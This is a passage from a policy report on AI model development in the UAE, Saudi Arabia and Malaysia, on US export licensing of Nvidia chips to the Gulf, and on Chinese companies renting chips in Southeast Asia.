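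The improvement in a year is still large. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the flagship 47 points on its Intelligence Index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The article presents this as a sign that a lab outside the US is closing the capability gap.

The gap in computing power has widened. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research center in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. By the same rule of thumb, the training took 3.8×10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. Three years later, the largest K2-Horizon run used only about a quarter more computing power than Falcon 180B's. Grok 4 had already used about a hundred times as much as the K2-Horizon run.

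The Chinese lead in computing is smaller, at least for the models whose training can be estimated. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, so if it was trained on as much text as K2-Horizon, the Emirati flagship, its training took about 1.7 times as many operations. K2-Horizon's scores suggest that a developer with good methods can build a capable model on modest equipment, and that the model trails GLM-5.2 for reasons besides a shortage of chips.

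### What K2-Horizon owes to foreign models

Starting from another developer's open weights saves most of the cost of a large training run. MBZUAI did this with K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a model can be good, but its makers learn little from building it about the first and largest stage of training. They also inherit whatever the original developer put into the model, including behavior they may not know how to find.

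K2-Horizon was not built from a foreign model's weights, and neither was its predecessor, which *K2-V2* (2025) describes as built from scratch. The team also wrote its own training software and designed some of the architecture. A 36-billion-parameter model using one of the team's designs came within a few points of the 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark while using about a seventh as many parameters per token.

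About 10 trillion of the training tokens were synthetic, meaning other AI models generated them. The team used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to solve 250 million mathematics problems, and used GPT-OSS to create 259 million programming tasks. For the final demonstrations, it relied mainly on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

The flagship passed 37.8 percent of Terminal-Bench attempts before reinforcement learning, 46.1 percent after it, and 70.2 percent after the final stage, when it learned from those demonstrations, written mostly by Chinese models. That stage accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. Part of that gain was probably familiarity with the test's required format, because badly formatted replies fell from 3.26 per attempt to 0.11. Even so, K2-Horizon would have been noticeably worse without foreign models to learn from.

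Relying on American and Chinese models does little to limit the Emirates' independence now. Neither government can recall model weights that MBZUAI has already downloaded, and the university could already use the same models to generate training data for a restricted run. But if American and Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the team would eventually have to rely on aging models or its own to generate that data.

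### Falcon and Jais

TII's recent models are much smaller than Falcon 180B, and the institute appears to have moved away from competing on size. Its Falcon-H1 family is technically original. Each layer combines the attention mechanism found in most language models with a second mechanism that keeps a running summary of the text (*Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*, 2026). In October TII introduced Falcon-Emirati, a model with 7 billion parameters designed to understand the Emirati dialect, according to the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026). TII's own announcement emphasizes dialect and culture (Alsuwaidi, *Falcon-Emirati*, 2026).

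G42's Jais models also specialize in Arabic. *Jais 2* (2026) presents a 70-billion-parameter version that MBZUAI, the G42 company Inception and the American chipmaker Cerebras trained from scratch. The developers know of no larger open Arabic-centered model trained from scratch.

Jais 2 averaged 65.8 on an Arabic test suite in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), about the same as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from 2024. It beat a much larger and newer Qwen model on Arabic exam questions, 81.3 to 77.5. But it solved only 19.5 percent of one set of programming problems, against 37.2 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Weak programming seriously limits how much a model can help with AI research, where much of the work is writing and testing code.

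### Saudi Arabia's bought and adapted models

The Saudi government's data and AI authority developed the national model, ALLaM, before Humain existed. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some versions were built on Meta's Llama 2 and others were trained from scratch, with a dataset of more than 3 trillion Arabic and English tokens. Humain later adopted the 34-billion-parameter version for its chatbot. If that version was trained on 3 trillion tokens, its training took about 6×10²³ operations, a quarter of the total for the K2-Horizon flagship.

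Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, rated the model's Arabic highly, but the test had only 23 prompts, each run five times, and three American models graded the answers. The results are evidence that the chatbot is usable, but they provide little evidence about advanced research.

Humain commissioned its next, more capable model from the Chinese developer MiniMax and announced it as humain-m3 in September 2026, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). The name suggests that it is a version of MiniMax M3. Buying may have been cheaper or quicker than building, so the purchase doesn't prove that Humain couldn't have trained such a model, but Humain's engineers got less practice as a result.

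Other partnerships have a similar division of labor. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Humain and the Canadian developer Cohere agreed in July on a large computing project and on developing models for businesses and governments. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) notes that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing big American partnerships. Humain can therefore choose which foreign developers to learn from, but the American government may object to the Chinese ties when it decides on the next chip shipment.

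So far Humain looks more like a data-center host and a customer than a developer of large models. If xAI trains models in Saudi Arabia as planned, it will bring the expertise.

### Malaysia

Malaysia has many data centers but the least evidence of local model development. The conglomerate YTL, which has data centers in Johor, launched a Malaysian model called ILMU in 2025. A smaller company, Mesolitica, makes the MaLLaM models. In *MyCulture* (2025), a test of knowledge about Malaysian culture, MaLLaM Small 2.5 scored 19.5 with free-form answers and 38.3 with answers in a set format. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38.4 and 41.0.

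A Malaysian model scored lower than an American one on a test of Malaysian culture, so it is unlikely to do better on anything harder. The test is more than a year old, and Malaysian engineers may be better at running clusters than at building models. But the large training runs in Johor belong to foreign companies, and a restricted run there would almost certainly need a foreign team too.

### Where the researchers are

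Head counts for these teams are scarce. The most specific Saudi figure, more than 400 experts and 160 government organizations, covers those who helped compile ALLaM's data, and few of the experts would know how to train a model. In November, Humain was running hands-on courses to address what Alhamawi (2026), in *Humain targets Saudi Arabia’s AI skills gap with hands-on training*, calls the country's AI skills gap. Courses can teach people to use AI tools and maintain data centers fairly quickly. Engineers experienced in training models take longer to develop, because they learn much of the craft from watching large runs fail.

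Some of the UAE's AI expertise is abroad. MBZUAI's model institute was founded only in May 2025 and works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to Cornelißen. The university's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University. Recruiting from abroad gave Abu Dhabi a capable team much faster than training students would have.

The team's ties to the United States also make it less useful for restricted work. A ban by Congress would bind the California staff, and the American citizens in Abu Dhabi might face prosecution when they went home. The K2-Horizon team kept backup copies of its models in Amazon's cloud. The institute would have to find out which staff would stay under those conditions, and they might well be the ones with the fewest job offers elsewhere.

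### AI systems in place of researchers

Much of model development consists of choosing a small experiment, writing the code, running it and deciding what to try next, and an AI agent can do all of that. In one set of experiments, the K2-Horizon team tested nine learning rates (how far each adjustment moves the weights) for every small model and batch size. An agent could run such a search overnight without a specialist present.

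Automation has already replaced some human labor in building these models. Hundreds of experts assembled ALLaM's data, while other AI models wrote most of K2-Horizon's synthetic text with little human checking. A program also checked the flagship model's loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run when the loss rose too far. The team deliberately left repeated failures for an engineer to judge.

Judgment is harder to replace, because small experiments can mislead. The mixture of training data that worked best in the team's 1.5-billion-parameter tests was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion parameters. An inexperienced group might have trusted the small result and wasted months of computing. An AI system doing research could prevent this mistake if it had learned enough from similar experience, and the strongest American models are probably the best candidates.

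Those models are usually available only over a network. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights, can see how customers use the models, and can close accounts. Even if OpenAI runs its models on G42's chips in Abu Dhabi, G42 doesn't get the weights. The US government can also intervene, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos in June. A host that planned to staff a banned project with American AI would need help from companies subject to the ban.

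Open-weight models avoid this problem, since a host can run them on its own chips without telling anyone. K2-Horizon could do some of the work. But on Terminal-Bench it averaged 24.9 turns per attempt and passed 70.2 percent, while Fable 5 took fewer than half as many turns and passed 80.4 percent. On CritPt, the test closest to original research, K2-Horizon solved fewer than one problem in eleven. Running many copies could make up for its slowness, but the copies would compete with the training run for chips and would help less with problems that none of them can solve.

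An American developer moving its own project abroad would be in a much better position than a host country starting one. It could bring its strongest model, unpublished methods and a few experienced people, and use local engineers mainly to keep the machines running, so the quality of Falcon or ALLaM would hardly matter.

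## The terms on which the UAE and Saudi Arabia receive American chips

A developer can send a model's weights to Abu Dhabi in an afternoon, but the American chips to train it on can be shipped there only with the US government's permission. The published terms cover who receives the chips, how many they may buy, and which countries' companies must not obtain them. They do not limit the size or abilities of models that American companies train on lawfully obtained chips.

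Since July 2026, the UAE government and a short list of companies there have needed no licence to receive American chips. Saudi buyers still need a licence, which sets a maximum quantity.

### From the first licences to the 2025 framework

The United States has restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023 because officials feared that the chips would end up in China. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a Bloomberg report, describes how the Biden administration slowed approvals while it worked on a global system to cap sales to many countries, including the UAE. That system became the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later declined to enforce.

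G42 had meanwhile been trying to satisfy Washington. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, which depended largely on G42's promise to end its ties with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The deal came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a page that promotes the Emirati case in Washington.

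The present arrangement dates from President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, when the two governments agreed on a framework for technology cooperation. The figures usually quoted for it come from unnamed sources. Malay Mail (2025), carrying a Reuters story, reported a draft under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest. G42's share alone would have provided three or four times the computing power the Biden rule would have allowed the whole country.

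At 2 kilowatts per chip, the annual quota of 500,000 chips would need about a gigawatt, so filling the Abu Dhabi campus at that rate would have taken five years. G42's annual share would fill the two buildings that are now finished.

The quota was larger than some American officials wanted. At one point before the trip, the plan had been to approve about 100,000 chips a year, according to The Star, and some officials thought Washington got too little in return for the increase, especially on China. They also thought the security conditions lacked detail. Malay Mail's source said a working group would settle those conditions later, along with the definition of an advanced chip.

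In return, the UAE promised to invest in the United States, but accounts of the promise differ. Malay Mail's sources said G42 would have to build a similar facility in America for each one it built at home. The White House said the UAE would build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. By October, The Star was describing a dollar-for-dollar match between chip shipments and Emirati investment. None of these versions limits what anyone may train, but the promise let Washington adjust the pace of chip approvals to the pace of Emirati spending.

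Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also offered the reassurance that "American companies will operate the data centres", according to The National (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. That fits the reported split, in which four out of five chips went to American companies.

The UAE waited a year for its first batch of advanced chips, although it had an agreement with the US president and had promised to invest $1.4 trillion. BIS issued the first licences under the agreement around October 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans for matching investment. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, but none for G42. Microsoft got a licence in early November, again without G42, as The American Bazaar noted. On 19 November 2025 the US government authorized G42 to buy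 up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Emirati ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS replaced most of this case-by-case licensing with a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register), moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of favored countries. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the list also includes NATO countries and other allies, and that the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, which are groups of countries that coordinate their export rules.

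BIS requires a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they are also in A:5 or A:6, and to Chinese and certain other companies anywhere. The UAE had needed licences because it was in D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The July rule removed it from that group. Without a further provision, only companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries would still have needed a licence to buy these chips for use in the UAE.

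BIS kept the licence requirement for chips going to the UAE, except where the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. For the most powerful chips, as the law firm Covington points out, BIS relied on the worldwide licence requirement from a Biden-era rule, which it had stopped enforcing almost everywhere else. A company that is not on the list therefore faces tighter restrictions on chips in the UAE than in most of Europe.

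The rule treats the possible recipients as follows:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Limit on the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No end date |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | Ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
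| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No | BIS intends to review licence applications favorably |
| Anyone else | No | May apply for approval |

The approval of government agencies is broad and includes the Ministry of Defense, but the state owns so much that it's hard to tell which organizations count as agencies. A state oil company clearly needs a licence, but TII, which trained the Falcon models, might count as an agency. MBZUAI, which trained the K2-Horizon models, might count as an agency or as a grantee, and grantees aren't covered.

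The eight American companies can receive chips without a licence and can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception for a wide range of other controlled goods. BIS gives the example of thermal imaging cameras for guarding data centers. The law firm Steptoe notes that G42 and Core42 can also receive chips without a licence but can't use that exception. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would have to apply before it could receive its own chips in Abu Dhabi.

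The secretary of commerce has to decide on an application within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider the applicant's compliance record as well as American security and foreign policy interests. A company that wanted to host a training run for a banned project would therefore be applying to the government that enforced the ban.

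The rule sets no maximum number of chips, but the annual quota may survive as an understanding between the two governments, since the Commerce Department called the new access consistent with the May 2025 framework. *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, a Jerusalem Post summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the change as removing limits on American companies with planned data centers in the UAE. The rule also does not make matching investment a condition of approval, although BIS said separately that the UAE had committed to it.

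BIS estimates that the rule will eliminate the need for about 50 licence applications a year, for goods of every kind, but a single licence can cover many chips. One approval in November 2025 covered 35,000 for G42. At the performance figures used earlier for the Abu Dhabi buildings, those chips could exceed 10²⁵ operations in a little over three days and reach about 2.7×10²⁶ in 90 days, roughly half the computation used to train Grok 4.

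The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, disputes press reports that controlled goods no longer need licences in the UAE under the rule, because BIS must still approve recipients by name. The objection is correct for companies that are not on the approved list. But the list includes the main cloud providers and the lead developer of the Abu Dhabi campus, so the press reports were nearly accurate for most of the chips anyone now plans to install in the country.

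The July text doesn't make clear whether "all end users" includes customers who rent computing time, such as a startup using G42's chips from an office in London. If it did, G42 would need a licence to rent to anyone except other approved entities, which would be an unusual restriction for a cloud business. BIS's separate November 2026 rule on renting out computing power would also have been largely unnecessary, at least for the UAE. More likely, the end user is whoever operates the chips, and an ordinary American or European customer can rent them.

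### G42's change of nationality

The Federal Register gives G42's approval a deadline of 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, and the law firms Covington and Steptoe give the same date. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a note by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, gives 10 April.

If G42 and Core42 haven't become American companies by then, they must apply for approval like any other company. BIS added a note that makes their approval expire automatically on that date unless the agency gives notice otherwise. So conversion might not be enough without action by BIS, though it is hard to imagine BIS asking G42 to become American and then letting the approval lapse just because it didn't give notice.

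The rule doesn't define an American company. G42 could incorporate in Delaware in a day without changing anything else. The eight companies on the American list are there because they are headquartered in the United States, which is a stricter test than incorporation. Ownership could also be the test. G42's shareholders have included the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American investment firm Silver Lake. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become owned mainly by American investors. It is unclear how far the plan has progressed.

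The condition that G42 move its headquarters to the United States doesn't concern its computing, but it could matter more to a restricted training run than any of the others. G42 is now a foreign company run by Sheikh Tahnoun, the Emirati president's brother, and an act of Congress against training large models would have little direct legal effect on it. If G42 moved, the act would probably apply to it as it would to Microsoft. A court could fine the company, and its American directors could be personally liable. Sheikh Tahnoun would be giving up some of G42's independence from American law in exchange for a dependable supply of chips.

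Missing the deadline might also do G42 little harm. It could win a new approval within 30 days, or go back to applying for licences. The deadline concerns permission to receive chips, so G42 would presumably keep the chips it already has. Whether Washington could do anything about those is a question of enforcement.

### The dispute over China and MGX

The critics make two separate arguments against these terms, one about China and one about money.

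The older argument is about China. The UAE does a great deal of business with China, and G42 worked with Huawei until American pressure ended the relationship. Freifeld reports that licences for G42 were contentious inside the administration, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told her that the July rule left no room for that debate. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but said this didn't mean it had "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". His objection is to the lack of a track record, so it would apply even if no chips had leaked.

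The administration's main reply is that refusing chips would have pushed the Gulf toward China. Sacks said Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East". This argument depends on China having an alternative to sell. In 2025 Huawei was offering Emirati customers a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, a generation-old model, along with remote access to better systems in China. Some of Trump's own officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei couldn't compete. A few thousand old chips are no substitute for 500,000 new American ones a year, so Washington could have asked for more, at least in 2025.

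BIS defends the July rule on different grounds. It cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran, its status as a Major Defense Partner, its trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also says the UAE has a working export control system and that an American export control officer is stationed there. The war appears to have mattered a good deal. According to the Wall Street Journal, Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years, and after the fighting began they went directly to the White House, pointing to the trade benefits India gained after becoming a major defense partner in 2016.

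G42 is piloting its own monitoring system, the Common Operating Picture. The UAE embassy says the system uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and lets American partners check in real time that only authorized users have access. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, praised it as "a voluntary framework". If it works as described, it would address much of the concern about Chinese customers. But the embassy's page is an advertisement, and the embassy also promised there that the campus would have 500 megawatts in 2026, when 200 were finished by early December. Because the system is voluntary, it is also unclear what would happen if G42 stopped taking part.

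The argument about money concerns MGX's ties to the Trump family. MGX, which has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid with USD1, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. USD1 is issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the payment was a major source of business for the new currency. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had also secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million from the deal. She called the July rule corrupt and asked Lutnick and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, to testify. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California said it looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme".

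The White House denies any conflict of interest. CNBC observes that nothing in the rule shows that the Emirati dealings with World Liberty influenced it, but a federal regulation would be unlikely to mention such influence. Most of the rule can be adequately explained without the payments, since the UAE had just helped the United States in a war and eight of the largest American technology companies gained from easier shipments. The provision on MGX, an investment firm, is harder to explain because BIS gives reasons for favoring the UAE as a country but none for singling out one firm.

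The weakest term in the rule is BIS's promise to favor license applications "involving" MGX. MGX still needs a license for each export, and BIS can attach conditions or refuse. But "involving" could cover a data center that MGX merely finances, and because MGX finances many data centers, other companies may benefit from the promise.

The dispute matters to a would-be haven mainly because it makes the permission less dependable. If the critics are right that business ties helped produce the permission, a president without those ties would have less reason to keep it. BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, as export control law allows, and put it into force the day it became public. A later administration could presumably withdraw it just as quickly.

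### Saudi Arabia's licences

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the July rule. It is not in Group A:5, and it remains in D:4, so chips going there need a licence even if the buyer is American. xAI can receive chips in the UAE without a licence, but that approval does not cover Saudi Arabia, where it plans to build with Humain.

The main Saudi permission dates from 19 November 2025, the day Trump hosted Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman at an investment forum in Washington. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that Humain and G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*), so the licence covered about 6 percent of its planned purchase.

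Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department didn't spell out. It said only that BIS was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance. In January, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called this a vague mandate and asked the department to publish the requirements and a timetable for delivery. The memo strongly supports building American-equipped data centers in the Gulf, and Mohammed Soliman, who wrote it, wanted exporters to know what they had to do. He suggested public standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries, but not for limits on training.

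Humain may have ordered more chips than its licence allows. If the 18,000 Nvidia chips for its first sites and the roughly 27,000 it announced in October 2026 are separate orders, they total about 45,000, or 10,000 over the limit. The overrun could be larger, because the licence counts chips in GB300 equivalents and some of the new ones are from a more powerful generation. Humain may have obtained further licences without announcing them, or the later deliveries, due from mid-2027, may be awaiting approval.

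Nvidia's competitor AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that Humain was using its MI355X processors in production, so Humain has at least some advanced American chips running. AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. The Commerce Department expressed the 2025 limit as an equivalent quantity of Nvidia chips, which suggests that AMD's chips also count toward it, but the published statement doesn't make this clear.

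The larger projects would need far more chips than Humain's licence allows. A 500-megawatt data center for xAI could hold about 250,000 at 2 kilowatts each, seven times as many. Until BIS approves those exports, the Saudi site most suitable for moving an American training run is only planned and under contract.

Approvals may have become harder to get in November 2026, when Jensen Huang's exit as Nvidia's chief executive threw the company into turmoil. Huang had personal relationships with Gulf leaders. Soliman told Hancock that the deals rested on agreements between governments and would continue without him, though with less momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but to focus more on checking who uses its chips. The Gulf governments' more immediate worry was that Washington would approve fewer exports.

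Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass a group of chip-control bills that included the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, and supporters hoped to attach them to the annual defense bill. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also wanted chip controls in that bill. The executive branch issues export licences, so Congress can't easily block a particular shipment to Humain, but it could change the rules BIS follows in deciding.

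### Whether any term limits what the chips may train

One published policy, which BIS announced in May 2025, concerns training. An exporter may need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will use advanced chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5, and that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy also covers Americans who provide services for such training. According to Covington, the policy still applies to exports to the UAE's approved entities, because the July rule left all of BIS's controls on end uses and end users in place.

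If G42 planned to train a model to help a Chinese laboratory design weapons, an exporter that knew of the plan would need a licence to supply the chips. That requirement wouldn't apply if the customer were a Chinese retailer that wanted better translations, though other rules on Chinese customers might. OpenAI would break none of the published export terms if it used the same chips to train a system meant to design its own successor, with 10²⁷ operations and no safety testing.

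The unpublished terms could be stricter. The conditions on the 35,000-chip licences might mention training, and so might the "responsible AI" standards in the agreement between Microsoft and G42. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to American security standards and "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure", which could mean nearly anything. But a limit on the size or abilities of models seems unlikely, because no American law restricts training on those grounds and the administration has been trying to sell as much American computing as it can. It would have had little reason to forbid OpenAI from training models in Abu Dhabi that the company may train in Texas.

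If Congress passed a ban, BIS could add a matching condition to the approvals. The May 2025 policy is a precedent for tying chip exports to the purpose of training, and BIS could broaden it by setting a limit on the number of operations. G42's monitoring system might help enforce such a condition, since a program that tracks every workload should detect 100,000 chips running the same one for weeks.

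Even without a new condition, the approved list would hinder a company trying to escape a ban. OpenAI can receive chips in the UAE because it is an American company, and for the same reason it would have to obey Congress. If some of its researchers left to start an independent company in Abu Dhabi, the ban might not apply to them, but the new company wouldn't be on the list. It would have to ask the US government for approval or rent chips from someone already approved.

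Emirati government agencies are the exception, because they can receive any number of chips without a licence. Their approval has no end date, and Congress has no authority over what they train. Under the published terms, a ministry could buy 35,000 chips, hire researchers and run a training project itself, provided that the work didn't serve a prohibited weapons use.

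## How Chinese developers came to train models in Southeast Asia

While G42 and Humain waited for American licences, a company in Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips for a data center in Malaysia without a licence. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were outside the country groups for which every shipment of advanced chips needed approval. Chinese companies couldn't buy the chips there, because the licence requirement also applied to them abroad, but they could rent them. By 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models in the region, making it the closest thing so far to a working haven.

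### Johor's growth

Fortune (2025) traces the data-center boom in Johor partly to scarcity in Singapore, which imports its water and power. Singapore stopped approving new data centers for about three years starting in 2019, and this moratorium led developers to build across the strait instead.

At the end of 2023, customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of data-center capacity in Johor. By August 2026 the figure was above 2,300 megawatts, according to the market research firm Structure Research, as reported by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (2026). However, much less capacity has been built than contracted. Johor's largest site, which Epoch AI puts at 473 megawatts, would be about a fifth of the contracted total.

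The national figures also include both planned and completed projects. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that Malaysia approved data-center and cloud investments worth RM123.5 billion, roughly $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. These investments covered 86 projects and made up 35 percent of all the investment the country approved. Malaysia has approved 117 data centers in all, but only 55 were operating in November, according to Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*.

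The investment minister put the maximum power demand of the 117 sites at about 23,500 megawatts. That averages 200 megawatts each, as much as the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi, so the figure must describe the sites at full size, which they may not reach for years, if ever. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, with half of it meant for Chinese clients.

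Nobody publishes the share of capacity that Chinese customers use. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live capacity in the four countries has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. For Malaysia and Thailand, her figure is above 45 percent (Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). The New York Times counted sites instead and found that at least 29 of 85 large data centers, or 34 percent, had Chinese owners or customers (Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). The two results are fairly close, but both include buildings where a Chinese company owns a stake and someone else uses the chips.

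### Speedmatrix, YTL and Alibaba

The best-documented arrangement involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, as The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in October 2025.

A year later the newspaper reported that the chips were for Alibaba and its customers. According to its account, as summarized in Stanciuc (2026), *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, Alibaba would promise to be a customer, and Megaspeed would use the promise to raise money, buy Nvidia chips and put them in data centers that other companies ran. Alibaba and its own customers would then use the chips over the network. Five people told the newspaper that Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba in a Johor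 data center built by YTL, the conglomerate behind the Malaysian model ILMU. YTL Power denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

Company filings support the link to Alibaba. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The pledge gave Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations, and it was still in force in November 2026. An ordinary cloud customer has no such claim on the provider's servers, so Alibaba appears to be partly a financier of these chips.

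Reuters later obtained records of 110 contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) gives their total value as 13.3 billion US dollars. This total overstates Megaspeed's business because it includes deposits, loans and amendments to earlier contracts. The quantities in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) are more useful because they allow a rough estimate of the number of chips. The prices in the records fit a server with eight H100s, which typically sold for about a quarter of a million dollars, and a rack of 72 Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100 and H200), which typically sold for between three and four million.

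| Entries | Units | Value | Price per unit | Probable chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers ordered by Speedmatrix | 3,450 | $843 million | $244,000 | 27,600 |
| H200 servers ordered by Speedmatrix | 3,066 | $746 million | $243,000 | 24,500 |
| GB300 systems ordered by Speedmatrix | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,900 |
| Blackwell systems covered by Apex's deposits | 1,055 | $3.64 billion | $3.5 million | 76,000 |

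The rows may overlap, since Apex's deposits could have paid for some of the GB300 systems. Reuters couldn't establish which transactions went through. If Megaspeed had received everything Apex put deposits on, Alibaba would have had access to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, three quarters of what the first two Abu Dhabi buildings can hold.

A smaller estimate is probably more reliable. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers in one purchase, and a separate $445 million agreement with Apex covers 2,248 "computing modules". If these are the same machines, Alibaba was renting about 18,000 H200s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would pass 10²⁵ operations in 16 days and reach about 5.6×10²⁵ in 90 days, close to the published estimate for GPT-5.

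It is not known which models were trained on these machines. The records don't identify the final users or show whether Chinese companies connected to the chips. The New York Times also reported that Alibaba co-founded a laboratory in Hangzhou where researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games, but it couldn't determine whether the laboratory used any of Megaspeed's chips. Alibaba denies any military work.

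U.S. officials have investigated whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies evade export controls on Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot

ByteDance rented from several suppliers. The largest cluster is probably one in Johor that it uses with the American company Oracle. The size of that cluster is the biggest source of uncertainty in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, to count every chip available to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk also cites Wall Street Journal reporting on capacity that ByteDance arranged through Aolani, a cloud company founded in Singapore.

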